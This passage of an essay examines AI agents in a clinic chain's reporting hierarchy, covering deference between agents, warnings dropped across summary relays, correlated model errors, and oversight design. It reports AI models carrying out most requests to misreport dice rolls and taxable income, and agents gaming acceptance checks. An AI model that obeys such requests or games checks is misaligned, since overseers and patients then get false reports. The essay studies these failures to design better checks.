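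The conference also had two levels. One agent wrote a recommendation, and another made the final decision with access to the same paper and reviews. They agreed in 933 of 944 cases. Even when the deciding agent had instructions to override recommendations that merely counted votes, they agreed in 891 of 939. The deciding agent may have deferred, or both agents may have read the evidence the same way. Both explanations are about equally bad for a leader who hoped that an extra level would catch mistakes.

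A rough calculation extends the committee results to a longer chain. If reports drop both limitations from between 20 and 65 percent of claims, 35 to 80 percent of claims keep at least one. If a second relay treats the remaining claims the same way, between 12 percent (0.35²) and 64 percent (0.80²) still have a limitation after both relays. This assumes that the relays are independent, which Xie and colleagues did not test. The real figure could be higher, since a limitation prominent enough to be kept in one summary may well be kept in the next. It could also be lower, because some claims will reach the second relay with only one limitation left.

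The starting figures are uncertain too. Three people checked a sample of the reports, and their estimates of how often agents dropped both limitations from the cited claims ranged from 14 to 85 percent. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the rates themselves. AI models also filled all the senior roles, so the study can't show whether a human committee chair would have kept more of the limitations.

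Listing the role's duties in the prompt helped. Averaged over the models, majority-following fell from 48 to 28 percent, and the loss of limitations fell from 47 to 33 percent. The share of rulings that openly corrected the false fact rose from 9 to 25 percent.

### One model at several levels

If the regional agents and the senior agent are copies of one model, the senior agent is likely to misread whatever the regional agents misread. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that even different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs drawn from 15 open models judged the same claims, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.25.

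Suppose two agents each overlook a warning 30 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it 9 percent of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, both would miss it 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.70, or about 14 percent of the time. If they always made the same errors, both would miss it 30 percent of the time, so the second agent would be useless as a check.

People in one organization also share blind spots. Engineers and managers at several levels of NASA accepted burned O-rings for years. A company can replace one of its models in an afternoon, but it can't change its culture that quickly. However, the best models make the most similar errors, so a company that picks the two strongest may get less independence than it expects.

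### A leader who would rather not know

Cheaper information doesn't help much if the leader doesn't want it. In the earlier worked example, the audit was already free, and the chief executive still did better by not asking. An AI system that could check all forty clinics overnight wouldn't change her incentive, though it might weaken her excuse, since she could no longer say that checking cost too much.

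AI also gives leaders a new way to get dishonest results without asking for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants for each of ten die rolls, from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6, so participants could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it, and the researchers varied how participants could instruct the program.

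| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Another study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar. Participants who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, such as by telling the program to report every 2 as a 6. Those who used the dial could ask for profit and leave the method to the program, which gave them a form of plausible deniability.

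The 15 percent overstates the effect somewhat. The dial had seven settings and only one was scored as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have been counted as honest 14 percent of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the reported rolls instead, so the scoring can't explain the whole effect.

The vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives it. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked AI models to cheat no more often than they asked people. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from AI than from people.

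The responses of human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Four AI models, all now well out of date, carried out about 60 percent in the tax experiment and 95 percent in the dice experiment. Current models may refuse more often. If they don't, the clinic chain would lose a safeguard, because a scheduler who refuses to keep the notebook can stop the gaming without reporting it to anyone.

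A chief executive who tells an AI system to get every clinic to 90 percent without saying how is doing much the same as the participants who turned the dial. She can also choose between systems, and in an additional experiment, participants who saw agents' past reports preferred the dishonest agents, whether human or machine. Unlike a quiet word with a clinic manager, an instruction to an AI system usually leaves a dated record, and her choice of setting could later help an investigator show what she wanted.

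### Which chains would filter less

| Design choice | Likely to filter less | Likely to filter more |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | Records that the people being judged don't write | Clinic managers' own reports |
| Instruction | Keep every warning and its limitations | Share the important parts |
| Extra levels | Only where a level adds evidence | Relays that rewrite one another's summaries |
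| Checking | A different model or a person, with the original evidence | The same model, with only the summary |
| Control | The board sees the settings, the questions and all the answers | The leader can change the settings and choose among the answers |

The source of the facts probably matters most, because later steps in the chain can't restore facts that never entered it. Suppose the clinics' phone system logs each call automatically. An agent could compare these logs with the booking system and find the 70 patients at the first clinic who called well before their requests appeared in the booking system. At the second clinic, it would find people who called repeatedly before getting an appointment. It could do this even if nobody at either clinic said anything.

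The chief executive can still have her single page if each warning on it links to the original words. A fixed space for limitations should also help. In Zeng's tests with the small model, a format with set headings lost the least information after the first relay. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* reports that passing along a signal of uncertainty made every model tested less overconfident. Neither measure corrects mistakes. When Zeng planted a wrong name in the small model's messages, it survived to the end in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format.

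The checker should look at a clinic's figure before the system marks the target as met. Vaid recommends accepting agents' work only after it passes hidden tests, and phoning a few patients whom the clinic didn't choose would serve the same purpose. The order matters because warnings worked much better before acceptance. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating only from 96 to 68 percent.

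All of this costs money, and a company could easily buy the AI system to save money instead, by replacing four regional directors and a chief operating officer. In the cheapest version, one model summarizes the clinic managers' pages at two levels, and the chief executive decides who sees the result. She would probably hear less than before, even if the summaries were better written.
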